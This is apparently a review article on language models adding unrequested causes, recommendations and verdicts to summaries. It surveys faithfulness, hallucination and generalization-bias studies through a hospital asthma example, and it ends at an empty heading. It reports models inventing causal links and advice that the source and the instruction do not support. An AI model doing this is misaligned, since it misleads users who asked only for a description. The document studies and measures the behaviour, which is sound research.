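# Unrequested causes and recommendations in summaries written by language models

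## Describing, explaining and recommending: what a summary instruction covers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to condense long documents and to describe tables of figures in words. When a user asks only for a summary, the model often adds a possible cause, a recommendation or an overall judgement. Few researchers have studied this specific behaviour. Most of the relevant work is on broader topics, mainly hallucination and instruction following, and each topic uses its own terms.

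Suppose a hospital records 120, 118, 131, 158, 171 and 149 asthma visits in the six months from January to June. Someone gives these numbers to a model with the instruction "Describe the trend in two sentences." The model answers:

> Asthma visits rose 45%, from 118 in February to 171 in May, then fell to 149 in June. Pollen probably caused the rise, clinics should stock more inhalers, and the service is under strain.

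The answer keeps to two sentences, so it would pass a length check. The first sentence is a *description*, and anyone with the table can recompute every figure in it. The second sentence contains a causal claim, a recommendation and a verdict. A *causal claim* states that one thing produced, or may have produced, another, in this case that pollen probably drove the rise. A *recommendation* states that someone should do something, in this case that clinics should stock more inhalers, and the term includes any proposed follow-up action. A *verdict* is an overall judgement or conclusion, in this case that the service is under strain.

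The *source* is the text or data that the model has to summarise, which here is the six numbers. An *unrequested addition* is a summary statement of a kind that the instruction did not ask for and the source does not contain. The statements about the pollen, the inhalers and the strain are all unrequested additions.

### Why the four kinds need different evidence

Leek and Peng (2015) argued in *What is the question?* that the most frequent failure in data analysis is mistaking the type of question. They distinguish six types. A descriptive analysis summarises the measurements in one data set "without further interpretation". An exploratory analysis searches for patterns that might suggest hypotheses, and an inferential one quantifies whether a pattern is likely to hold beyond the data in hand. A predictive analysis uses some measurements to predict another for a single person or unit. A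 causal analysis estimates what happens to one measurement, on average, if another changes, and a mechanistic analysis looks for a change that always has the same specific effect. "Describe the trend" is a request for a descriptive analysis. If the data cover one year, a summary stating that asthma visits "rise every spring" would go beyond that request, because it makes a claim about other years.

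The gap is wider for the causal claim. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) writes the usual target of a causal analysis, the average treatment effect, as τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between the outcome with the supposed cause and the outcome without it. In the asthma case, Y(1) would be the number of visits in May with the pollen actually in the air, and Y(0) the number in that same May with very little pollen. Nobody observed Y(0). Adding a column of pollen counts to the data would not reveal it, because a respiratory virus might have spread in the same weeks.

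Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort data science tasks into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which includes causal inference. They show that data alone can mislead about causes. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. An algorithm that adjusts for birthweight, because it is associated with both smoking and infant death, can therefore make smoking look protective. A human expert would know that smoking affects birthweight and would not adjust for it. Because that knowledge comes from outside the data, Hernán and colleagues argue that no measure computed from the data can establish how accurate a causal estimate is.

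A recommendation requires an estimate of what the proposed action would do and a view of which outcomes matter and what they cost. Hernán and colleagues point out that a previous hospital stay helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but nobody would conclude that refusing to admit patients would save lives. The inhaler advice also lacks an estimate of its effect. Clinics may already have plenty of inhalers, or patients may own inhalers and use them badly. The advice could be useless even if the pollen claim is right.

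Neither classification includes a category for verdicts, which compare facts with a standard. "Under strain", for example, compares the number of visits with the capacity to handle them. A clinic with two nurses might be overwhelmed by 171 visits a month, while a large emergency department might handle them easily. The table contains no figure for capacity.

People also mix explanation with description when they write about data. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) collected 582 chart descriptions from 120 survey participants and sorted their 2,147 sentences into four levels: the chart's construction, its statistics, its visible trends, and contextual knowledge such as explanations. For example, a sharp fall in share prices in 2008 is a visible trend, while attributing it to the financial crisis is contextual knowledge. Sentences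 at this fourth level made up 12.9% of the collection. The survey had encouraged participants to go beyond the chart's basic elements and mention trends and insights, so the figure doesn't show what people write when asked only for a description.

### Support and request

Two tests apply to any statement in a summary: whether the source supports it and whether the instruction called for it. The literature often conflates them.

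A statement is *faithful* if the source supports it, whether or not anyone requested it. A *hallucination* is content in a summary that the source does not support, even if it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) defines hallucination this way and separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of financial text and tables, reports an intrinsic causal error in which one method wrongly tied a rise in revenue to low interest rates. The pollen explanation for the rise in asthma visits is extrinsic, though it may be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls content that is correct but absent from the source "factual hallucination" and notes that it could improve a summary.

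Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) formalize the support test in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. Let D be the source document, E outside knowledge about the world, and s a sentence of the summary.

- If D implies s, the sentence is faithful.
- If D contradicts s, the sentence is "Contradicting".
- If D alone does not imply s but D and E together do, the sentence is "Out-Dependent".
- If even D and E together do not imply s, and D does not contradict it, the sentence is "Fabricated".

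"Visits for this chronic lung disease peaked in May" is Out-Dependent, because the reader has to know what asthma is. "Pollen probably drove the rise" is Fabricated. It is general knowledge that pollen can set off asthma, but that doesn't show it caused the rise at this hospital.

Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by a mix of older and newer models. About 74% were faithful, 15% were contradicted or fabricated, and 9% were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, the contradicted or fabricated share was about 6%. These rates cover all kinds of errors, including wrong names and dates, with no separate figure for causes or recommendations. Recommendations fit the scheme awkwardly. Ding and colleagues set aside sentences without factual content in a "No-Fact" class, and an annotator could well put "clinics should stock more inhalers" there, which would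 leave it out of the count.

Other studies use different standards for what counts as supported. The rating guide in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lets raters confirm some claims through credible outside references when the source assumes widely accepted general knowledge. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) accepts reasonable implications as long as the original meaning explicitly supports them. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ only because the raters followed different rules.

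Much less has been published on the request test. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) paired BBC articles with specific requirements, such as a timeline of one company's history, and had people judge 100 such cases. The judges scored irrelevant information separately from factual consistency. Among the models tested, which are now outdated, GPT-3.5 Turbo was factually consistent in 80% of its summaries, against 71% for the slightly older text-davinci-003, but it was worse at leaving out irrelevant material, scoring 2.96 against 3.71 on a scale where 5 is best.

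Despite results like these, some taxonomies merge the two tests. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) lists departures from the instruction and departures from the context as subtypes of "faithfulness hallucination". *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) does the same with its categories for unmet task requirements and baseless information. Under this scheme, a sentence copied accurately from the source could count as a hallucination because it strayed from the subject the user set.

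The hospital example can show all four combinations if its table also includes a one-line note from the ward manager that says, "May is high because a neighbouring clinic closed and sent its patients here." The instruction still asks only for the trend.

| Statement in the summary | Does the source support it? | Did the instruction ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Visits fell from 171 in May to 149 in June." | Yes | Yes |
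| "Visits rose every month." | No | Yes |
| "May was high because a neighbouring clinic closed." | Yes | No |
| "Pollen probably drove the rise." | No | No |

The claim that visits rose every month is a description, as requested, but it is wrong because visits fell in February and June. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) records a real case in which a model wrote that a series had "increased steadily", although it dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. Requested content can also be interpretive. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout describe 102 charts under a prompt that asked for a section on "Real-World Significance". The models labelled 73.9% of their own claims in that section as speculative, meaning that the claims depended on information the models had not received. Those claims lack support by the models' own account, but the prompt had asked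 for them, so they do not count as unrequested additions.

The clinic closure is in the source, so including it in the summary is faithful and is not an unrequested addition. A user who wanted only the trend would delete it as irrelevant but would have no complaint about the summary's accuracy. The ward manager could still be mistaken, and a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

### Hard cases

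If the source says that the hospital changed its referral rules on 1 June, the sentence "After the policy change, visits fell" puts two recorded facts in order. It doesn't state that one produced the other, so it is not a causal claim under the definition above, but many readers will take it as one. Replacing the event with the date is a useful check. "In June, visits fell" does everything the instruction asked, so the policy change is mentioned for some other purpose, most likely to explain the fall. A count based on causal wording will miss such sentences. If the source never mentions a policy change, the summary has added an unsupported event.

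The sentence "Visits recovered" implies that visits have returned to a normal level, although the June figure is still 26% above February's. It also implies that the return is welcome, so it contains a small verdict as well as a description. For a hospital trying to prevent attacks, recovery would mean fewer visits, while for a private clinic that depends on appointments it would mean more. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "editorial labeling" for a blunter version, in which a model inserts evaluative words such as "debunked" that the source does not contain. A workable rule is to count a word as a verdict when checking it requires a standard that the source does not supply. "Fell by 22" requires no such standard, but "fell sharply" is a borderline case on which careful annotators will disagree.

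"The rise may reflect pollen" is still a causal claim, and it gives a reason to someone who asked for a trend. Lundgard and Satyanarayan treat hedged explanations the same way. Their fourth level includes a sentence saying that lower life expectancy in poor countries is "likely due to many societal factors". The hedge does affect the support test. General knowledge establishes that pollen *may* raise asthma visits, so a sentence that was Fabricated when stated confidently arguably becomes Out-Dependent when hedged.

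When the instruction is only "Summarise", the request test is much less useful for deciding what belongs in the summary. Liu and colleagues call such prompts underconstrained, because many different summaries would be good. A plain request to summarise covers any cause or recommendation in the source, so the summary could properly include the ward manager's note. The request does not cover a cause that the source lacks, because summarising means condensing what is there. The pollen claim is therefore still an unrequested addition, though a user who had hoped for some interpretation might not object.

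A user can make clear which kinds of statement a summary may contain by adding an instruction called a *scope constraint*. A *prohibition*, such as "do not suggest causes", is a scope constraint that excludes a kind of statement. A *field* is a named part of a required output, such as "Plan" or "Action items". Including a field does the opposite of a prohibition, because it is a way to request the kind of statement the field's name describes.

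### Defaults, chance and automatic judges

When an instruction leaves something unspecified, the model follows its defaults. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on code explanation, travel advice and product descriptions, using models that are now old. In 41.1% of cases, the models reliably met a requirement that the prompt had left out. Such defaults can change without notice. Between two releases of GPT-4o in 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write skimmable output.

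A model's defaults come largely from two stages of training. *Instruction tuning* trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. *Preference training* then makes it more likely to give the kinds of responses that human or automatic raters prefer.

Chance also affects what a model adds. *Sampling temperature* controls how often a model picks a less probable next word over the most probable one. Cossio (2025) notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that a high temperature raises the risk of hallucination. At any temperature well above zero, the same table and instruction may produce the pollen sentence on one run but not the next, so a single output is weak evidence of how often a model makes additions.

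An *LLM judge*, a language model that classifies or scores another model's text, usually counts them across thousands of outputs. The judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) receives a source document and one sentence of a summary, and returns 1 if the source supports every factual claim in the sentence and 0 if not. Its prompt instructs it to mark unsupported inferences and doubtful cases as unfaithful. A judge that followed these rules would reject the pollen claim and accept the clinic closure. It could not detect that the user wanted neither, because its prompt does not include the user's instruction.

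## How a description of a trend becomes a claim about its cause

Changing one connective or verb can add a causal claim to a summary, even if the rest of the sentence stays faithful to the source. The model may also supply a cause from general knowledge, or infer a motive or relation that the source only hints at.

### From "after" to "because of"

Suppose the hospital's records include the sentence "Visits fell after the hospital changed its referral rules", and the model writes "Visits fell because of the new referral rules". The model has added a causal link that isn't in the source. Visits might have dropped in June anyway. Treating one event as the cause of another merely because it came first is called the post hoc fallacy.

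*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Joshi and colleagues in which language models made this mistake after further training on artificial data. It also reports a test in which the order of events should have ruled a cause out. Each of 100 prompts stated a superstition, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and added two invented testimonies, one in which the bad luck seemed to start before the mirror broke and another in which something else explained it better. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The average rating was 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

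Carro and colleagues read these scores as signs of a causal illusion, but the evidence is weak. People who break mirrors may have bad luck for other reasons, so a likelihood above zero is not necessarily a causal claim.

### From "was associated with" to "lowers"

A model might summarize "Daily use of a preventer inhaler was associated with fewer asthma visits" as "Daily use of a preventer inhaler lowers asthma visits". The new verb turns an association into an effect, but patients who use their inhalers every day may also smoke less or see their doctor more often. The present tense also makes a finding about one group of patients read as a general rule.

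Researchers use word lists to tell causal claims from correlational ones. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) treats "lead to" and "contribute to" as causal, "associated with" and "linked with" as correlational, and a causal verb softened by "may" or "probably" as conditional. A classifier trained on 3,061 labelled sentences found a causal claim in 31.0% of 81,132 study conclusions. That figure excludes conditional claims, which the study merged with correlational ones because general readers have trouble telling them apart. Scientists' conclusions therefore often already contain causal wording, which a faithful summary would repeat.

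*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models restated associations as causes when answering medical questions. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and had to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. An LLM judge compared the claims with their quotations and sorted the claims that were not fully supported into four types, including "causal upgrade", in which an association is stated as a cause. Among about 7,000 claims with a valid quotation, the judge found 12 causal upgrades, with between 0 and 5 per model. It found about 2,700 "unsupported additions", in which the quotation did not cover everything in the claim.

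The low count doesn't show that models rarely invent causes, because a cause missing entirely from the quotation would probably have been counted in the much larger group of unsupported additions. Guidelines also consist largely of recommendations, so they contain few associations that a model could restate as causes. But not all the unsupported additions were invented, since the support was often elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

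### A cause from background knowledge

When a model summarizes data on asthma visits, "Visits rose from 118 in February to 171 in May" can become "Visits rose from 118 in February to 171 in May as the pollen season took hold". The model has learned from its training text that asthma, spring and pollen go together, so the labels on the data are enough for it to add pollen as a cause. If the same numbers were labelled as ice-cream sales, warm weather would be the obvious explanation.

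*When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) shows that a model can suggest causes for a trend from very little information. The researchers wanted text to accompany series of numbers, so they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain each series by "imagining real-world events that could cause them". The model received only the numbers and a hint about the subject, based on the name of the data file. Because the researchers requested the invented events, the exercise doesn't show how often a model would add them unprompted.

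### A motive or relation inferred from hints

Suppose the source reads, "The ward manager received the May figures on Monday and asked for two more nurses on Tuesday." The model writes, "Alarmed by the May figures, the ward manager asked for two more nurses." The model has added the alarm and a reason for the request. The manager may have planned the request for weeks. Researchers who study summaries of dialogues call this kind of error circumstantial inference.

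*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related tendency in nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The models and 100 people read two scenarios in which a causal connection was plausible but uncertain, then rated the link between the events from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "uncertain". The researchers measured unsupported inference as the average rating minus 4. They report that the models were more inclined than people to infer causes from ambiguous events.

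With only two scenarios, the result could depend heavily on their wording. The neutral point is also debatable, because the scenarios contained suggestive coincidences and a careful reader might reasonably lean towards a connection. More importantly for summaries, the models were asked to rate a link that the question had already suggested. A model that rates the link highly might never mention it when summarising the text.

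Mai and colleagues also looked for the tendency inside open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They ran the same task with and without a reminder not to infer unsupported links, and identified the internal features that changed most. Shifting the model's activity in the direction of the reminder weakened the causal stories. This suggests the tendency has an identifiable internal basis, at least in the smaller models they could examine.

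### Headlines written from correlations

The most direct experiments on turning correlations into causes come from Carro's group, which had models write news headlines from research abstracts. The pilot, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used 100 abstracts, and a larger study the same year used 1,000. The abstracts came from Spurious Correlations, a website that collects pairs of unrelated quantities that happen to move together. One abstract linked the number of films starring Will Smith to electricity generation in Kosovo.

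The larger study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro under two framings. In the first, the model played a journalist at a major media outlet. In the second, it played a senior researcher reporting their own findings on a university website. Human annotators gave each headline one of four labels:

- *Correlational* headlines link the two quantities without implying that one affects the other.
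- *Conditional causal* headlines present a cause with some doubt, as in "It Might Be Affecting Mastercard's Stock Prices!"
- *Direct causal* headlines state the cause outright, as in "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast".
- *No claim* headlines mention no relationship.

The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 for the journalist framing and 0.80 for the researcher framing. The table gives the share of headlines with either causal label.

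| Model | Journalist framing | Researcher framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

For comparison, Carro and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated a correlation into a cause. Carro and colleagues had expected the researcher role to make the models more careful. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more careful in that role, but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote slightly more causal headlines.

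Some abstracts included the warning that "correlation does not imply causation", and others contained causal wording. In the journalist framing, GPT-4o mini wrote 2.4% more causal headlines from abstracts with the warning than from those with causal wording. In the researcher framing, 59.2% of its headlines were correlational after the warning and 61.6% after causal wording. Its headlines were therefore no more cautious after the warning than after causal wording, though the differences are small. The abstracts also differed in other ways, so these results do not show that adding the warning to an abstract would produce more causal headlines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headlines varied more with the wording of the abstract. In the journalist framing, 85.7% were correlational when the abstract had the warning, 84.1% when it had neither cue and 71.7% when it had causal wording.

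When an abstract already claimed a cause, a causal headline only repeated that claim. The main rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often the models introduced a cause themselves.

The task also encouraged exaggeration. The journalist prompt in the pilot included instructions to write a "catchy and engaging" headline, although it also included an instruction to be journalistically honest. Some of the abstracts were jokes, including the Will Smith one, which described its own correlation as "shockingly electrifying", so a headline writer might reasonably have matched their tone. A user who wants two sentences on a trend in hospital visits hasn't asked for drama or humour.

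The pilot also tested a prompt in which the user mistakenly said that an experiment had uncovered a causal relationship. All three models then wrote causal headlines more often, and Carro and colleagues reported a 17% increase for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote fewer than the other two models had written without the false belief. Asking for a summary of "how the new rules cut visits" may have a similar effect, because the request contains the causal claim.

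### Rating a drug with no effect

All three models in the headline experiments are now superseded. The group's next paper, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, reported on the same three, so it adds a different kind of test but no evidence about newer models. The test, called a contingency judgement task, comes from psychology. Participants see a list of patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered, and judge whether the drug works. The relevant quantity is

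ΔP = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug).

If 40 of 100 patients recover with the drug and 40 of 100 recover without it, ΔP is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the records are no evidence that the drug helps.

Carro and colleagues built 1,000 such cases, each with 20 to 100 patient records and a ΔP of zero. Each model rated the drug's effectiveness ten times per case, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 76 and were never 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 41 and were 0 in 4.6% of cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's averaged 33 and were 0 in 20.5%. Drugs with invented names, such as "Glimber medicine", scored no lower than real ones, so prior information about real drugs cannot fully explain the ratings.

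The scale may have caused some of the errors, because the correct answer was at its very end and, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, models may avoid extreme values. In the example prompts from the 2024 version of the test, the model had to give a number without any explanation, and had just read that the drug could "potentially" resolve the patient's crisis. These models judged such lists badly under those conditions, but the test did not measure how often a model describing the same list in words would say, without being asked, that the drug works.

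### The same correlation under two requests

An experiment shows that what a user asks for strongly affects how newer models handle a correlation. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. In one, report-writing time had fallen by 40% on average after adoption, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time. Each model received every scenario ten times with a request for an academic examination of the causal relationships and ten times with a request for management advice.

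An LLM judge scored the 480 answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as another change at the same time or reverse causation. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of answers to the academic request were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of answers to the advice request.

Almost all the cautious advice came from the report-writing scenario, where the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or an explanation for management, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. But when Okumura then asked the models in one sentence to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", the share of cautious answers rose to between 73.3% and 100%.

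The contrast partly results from the design, because the academic prompt included an explicit request for causal scrutiny. The score measures whether an answer mentions alternative explanations, not whether it makes a causal claim. An answer that recommended a small trial without claiming that AI had saved any time could still score 0 or 1. Neither prompt requested a plain description, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would have summarised the 40% fall without a request for analysis or advice.

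### What studies of charts and time series count

Research on describing charts and series of numbers is closest to the hospital example, but most of the errors it counts are misreadings of the data. *CaTS-Bench* gives a model a series of numbers, a line plot and details such as the place and the unit of measurement. The model has to write one paragraph of four or five sentences that covers statistics, dates, patterns and anomalies, and compares the data with historical or global norms. The prompt does not request causes or recommendations, and it tells the model to focus on information evident in the data. However, the published example supplies historical figures and no global ones, so a model that attempts the global comparison has to rely on outside knowledge.

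The benchmark scores a caption partly by its similarity to a reference caption that people have rewritten. It also checks how many of the reference's numbers appear in the caption, and whether any minimum, maximum, mean or standard deviation in the caption is within 5% of the true value. No score measures invented causes separately. The caption "Visits peaked at 171 in May because of pollen" would get full credit for the maximum. Mentioning pollen might lower the caption's similarity to the reference, but so would any other difference in wording.

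On the simplest of these checks, the maximums stated by two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were correct at least 99.5% of the time. But a caption can pass the numerical checks and still contain an unsupported explanation.

The people who prepared the reference captions started from drafts by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models, and one of their editing rules was to remove causal claims and conjecture that the data did not support. They did not publish a count of these removals. A count would have been useful evidence on how often models add causes to descriptions of trends.

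In *CaTS-Bench*, LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, described an index of agricultural productivity in Malawi and ended its caption by "suggesting a need for economic development and productivity enhancement strategies", although nobody had asked for a recommendation. The paper does not remark on this addition. It discusses the caption as an example of restraint, because the model had not tried to guess the mean.

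Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChartInsighter*, sorted errors more finely. They had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old, summarise 20 line charts of time series. The models had to write only about the chart's construction, statistics and trends, the first three of Lundgard and Satyanarayan's four levels. The task excluded the fourth level, which includes explanations, because it requires knowledge of the subject. The researchers found 199 errors of ten types in the resulting 1,083 sentences.

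The most common errors were describing a trend in the wrong direction and leaving out important details, each making up 22.1% of the total. In another 12.6%, the models presented ordinary values as peaks or troughs, or local peaks and troughs as the overall extremes. Only 3.0% were wrong numerical values, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models rarely including anything that needed calculation. A further 12.1% were "junk descriptions", such as vague generalisations and lists of meaningless values. None of the ten error types covers invented causes, whereas some studies of clinical notes have a separate category for causal errors.

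The models may still have invented causes, even though that category is absent. The reviewers examined only the parts of each summary that belonged to the first three levels, so their review could have excluded explanations. The group's larger benchmark of 75 charts has the same gap. On that benchmark, GPT-4 made 0.48 errors per sentence and the ChartInsighter system made 0.14, but a summary with a low error rate could still attribute a rise in visits to pollen.

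Neither *CaTS-Bench* nor *ChartInsighter* counts invented causes separately from misread numbers. No known study measures how often models add causes when the user has asked only for a description of a trend. The figure of about 30% for headlines can't be used as an estimate, because it comes from a different task and old models. A direct measurement would need a narrower prompt than the one in *CaTS-Bench*, which asks for a comparison with global norms and so already leads the model to go beyond the data.

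## How a summary acquires recommendations and verdicts

Suppose a hospital tries out a new inhaler and reports, "Of the 60 patients who used the inhaler for twelve weeks, 41 had fewer asthma attacks than before." A model summarising this report can get from the finding to advice through a few small rewordings:

1. "Most patients had fewer attacks while using the inhaler" is still a faithful description.
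2. "The inhaler reduces attacks" leaves out the 60 patients and the twelve weeks. It also makes a causal claim.
3. "The inhaler is effective" is a verdict, because it depends on how large an improvement counts as effective.
4. "Clinics should offer the inhaler" is a recommendation. It depends on the price, the side effects and the alternatives, and the report mentions none of them.

Each version changes only a few words of the one before, so readers can mistake the advice for a paraphrase of the finding. The required format can also lead a model to add advice, as when a clinical note has a "Plan" field or a meeting summary has a list of action items.

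A closing verdict can draw on several facts. Suppose the source records that visits rose by 45%, that the average wait grew from 40 to 65 minutes and that no patient complained. A model might end its summary with "Overall, the department is struggling." That verdict gives the wait more weight than the absence of complaints, and another writer could conclude from the same facts that the department is coping well.

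### Broader conclusions in science summaries

The main evidence on models turning findings into advice comes from summaries of research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, and the other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles. Four models were already old at the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The six newer ones, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

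The researchers looked for three features in the way each text stated its results:

- *Generic wording* describes a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "the inhaler helps people with asthma".
- *Present tense* means "reduces attacks" instead of "reduced attacks".
- *Action-guiding statements* are recommendations, such as "clinicians should use the inhaler".

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as having a "generalised" conclusion if it had at least one of these features. They compared summaries with the original texts and did not assess whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Two people labelled the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, labelled 100 of them again. The researchers report good agreement, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

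Across all models and prompts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The newer models summarised only the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the lowest number among the newer models. Across all the tests, no Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the abstracts in how often they had generalised conclusions.

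Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to do worse, but their results for the plain request are mixed. On the same medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo reached 50 and LLaMA 2 reached 51, while the newer DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better, at 46 and 41. The evidence for a decline comes more from the other prompts and the full articles.

For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new medical studies for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies would be smaller. If 30% of the expert summaries had contained such a conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have. The odds ratio ranged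 from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, so it is possible to condense an article without broadening its claims. But these experts were writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the models might have compared better with press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate.

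### How many of the additions were recommendations

Peters and Chin-Yee published separate counts of each feature for the four older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each summarised the 200 abstracts with three prompts, and LLaMA 2 and Claude 2 each used one, for a total of 1,600 summaries. The table adds up the changes in both directions.

| Feature | Summaries that added it | Summaries that removed it |
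|---|---|---|
| Generic wording | 298 (18.6%) | 102 (6.4%) |
| Present tense | 259 (16.2%) | 80 (5.0%) |
| Recommendation | 40 (2.5%) | 58 (3.6%) |

Depending on the model and prompt, between 0.5% and 5% of summaries turned a descriptive finding into a recommendation, and between 2% and 5% did the reverse. Overall, the older models removed recommendations slightly more often than they added them. The two errors don't cancel out, because omitting a recommendation from one summary doesn't help someone who reads invented advice in another.

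The headline rate for these models in effect counts changes in tense, because under every combination of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is largely due to the definitions, since generic statements are in the present tense and recommendations usually are too. A summary that changed "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" therefore counted as much as one with a recommendation that doctors prescribe the drug.

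Peters and Chin-Yee published only totals for the newer models. After the plain request, the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion where the abstract had none ranged from 14% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 71% (LLaMA 3.3 70B). These totals don't show how many of the conclusions were recommendations, but it may be possible to work that out from the data the researchers have posted online.

Even the low counts for recommendations may be too high, because the category is broad. In one of three randomly selected examples that Peters and Chin-Yee give, an abstract reported that a procedure for patients with severely restricted blood flow to a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". That is better classed as a verdict, because it doesn't tell anyone to do anything, although a doctor might take it as encouragement. LLaMA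 3.3 70B used almost the same phrase, "an effective and safe treatment option", about a diabetes drug, and Peters and Chin-Yee discuss it as an example of generic wording.

In the other two examples, the abstract already implied a recommendation. One described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". The other mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider more formal designs. Both models made the recommendation explicit, which is a smaller addition than advising clinics to stock more inhalers on the basis of six monthly totals.

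### A request for accuracy and a lower temperature

Besides the plain request, Peters and Chin-Yee tried two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, which made no significant difference. The other, which included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies", roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). On the medical abstracts, DeepSeek's figure rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

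Recommendations also became more common under this prompt, but the numbers are small. They rose from 3 to 7 of 200 summaries for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 5 to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo. The confidence interval for the main result is wide, and the researchers tried only one wording, so other requests for accuracy might work differently. The prompt did not mention recommendations, so the result doesn't show what directly prohibiting them would do.

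Sampling temperature had a larger effect. For 400 of the summaries, the researchers set it to 0, the least random setting, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This suggests that the broader wording was often not the model's most probable choice. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries, although many chat applications don't let users change the setting. They don't report a separate temperature result for recommendations.

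### Explanations and criticism

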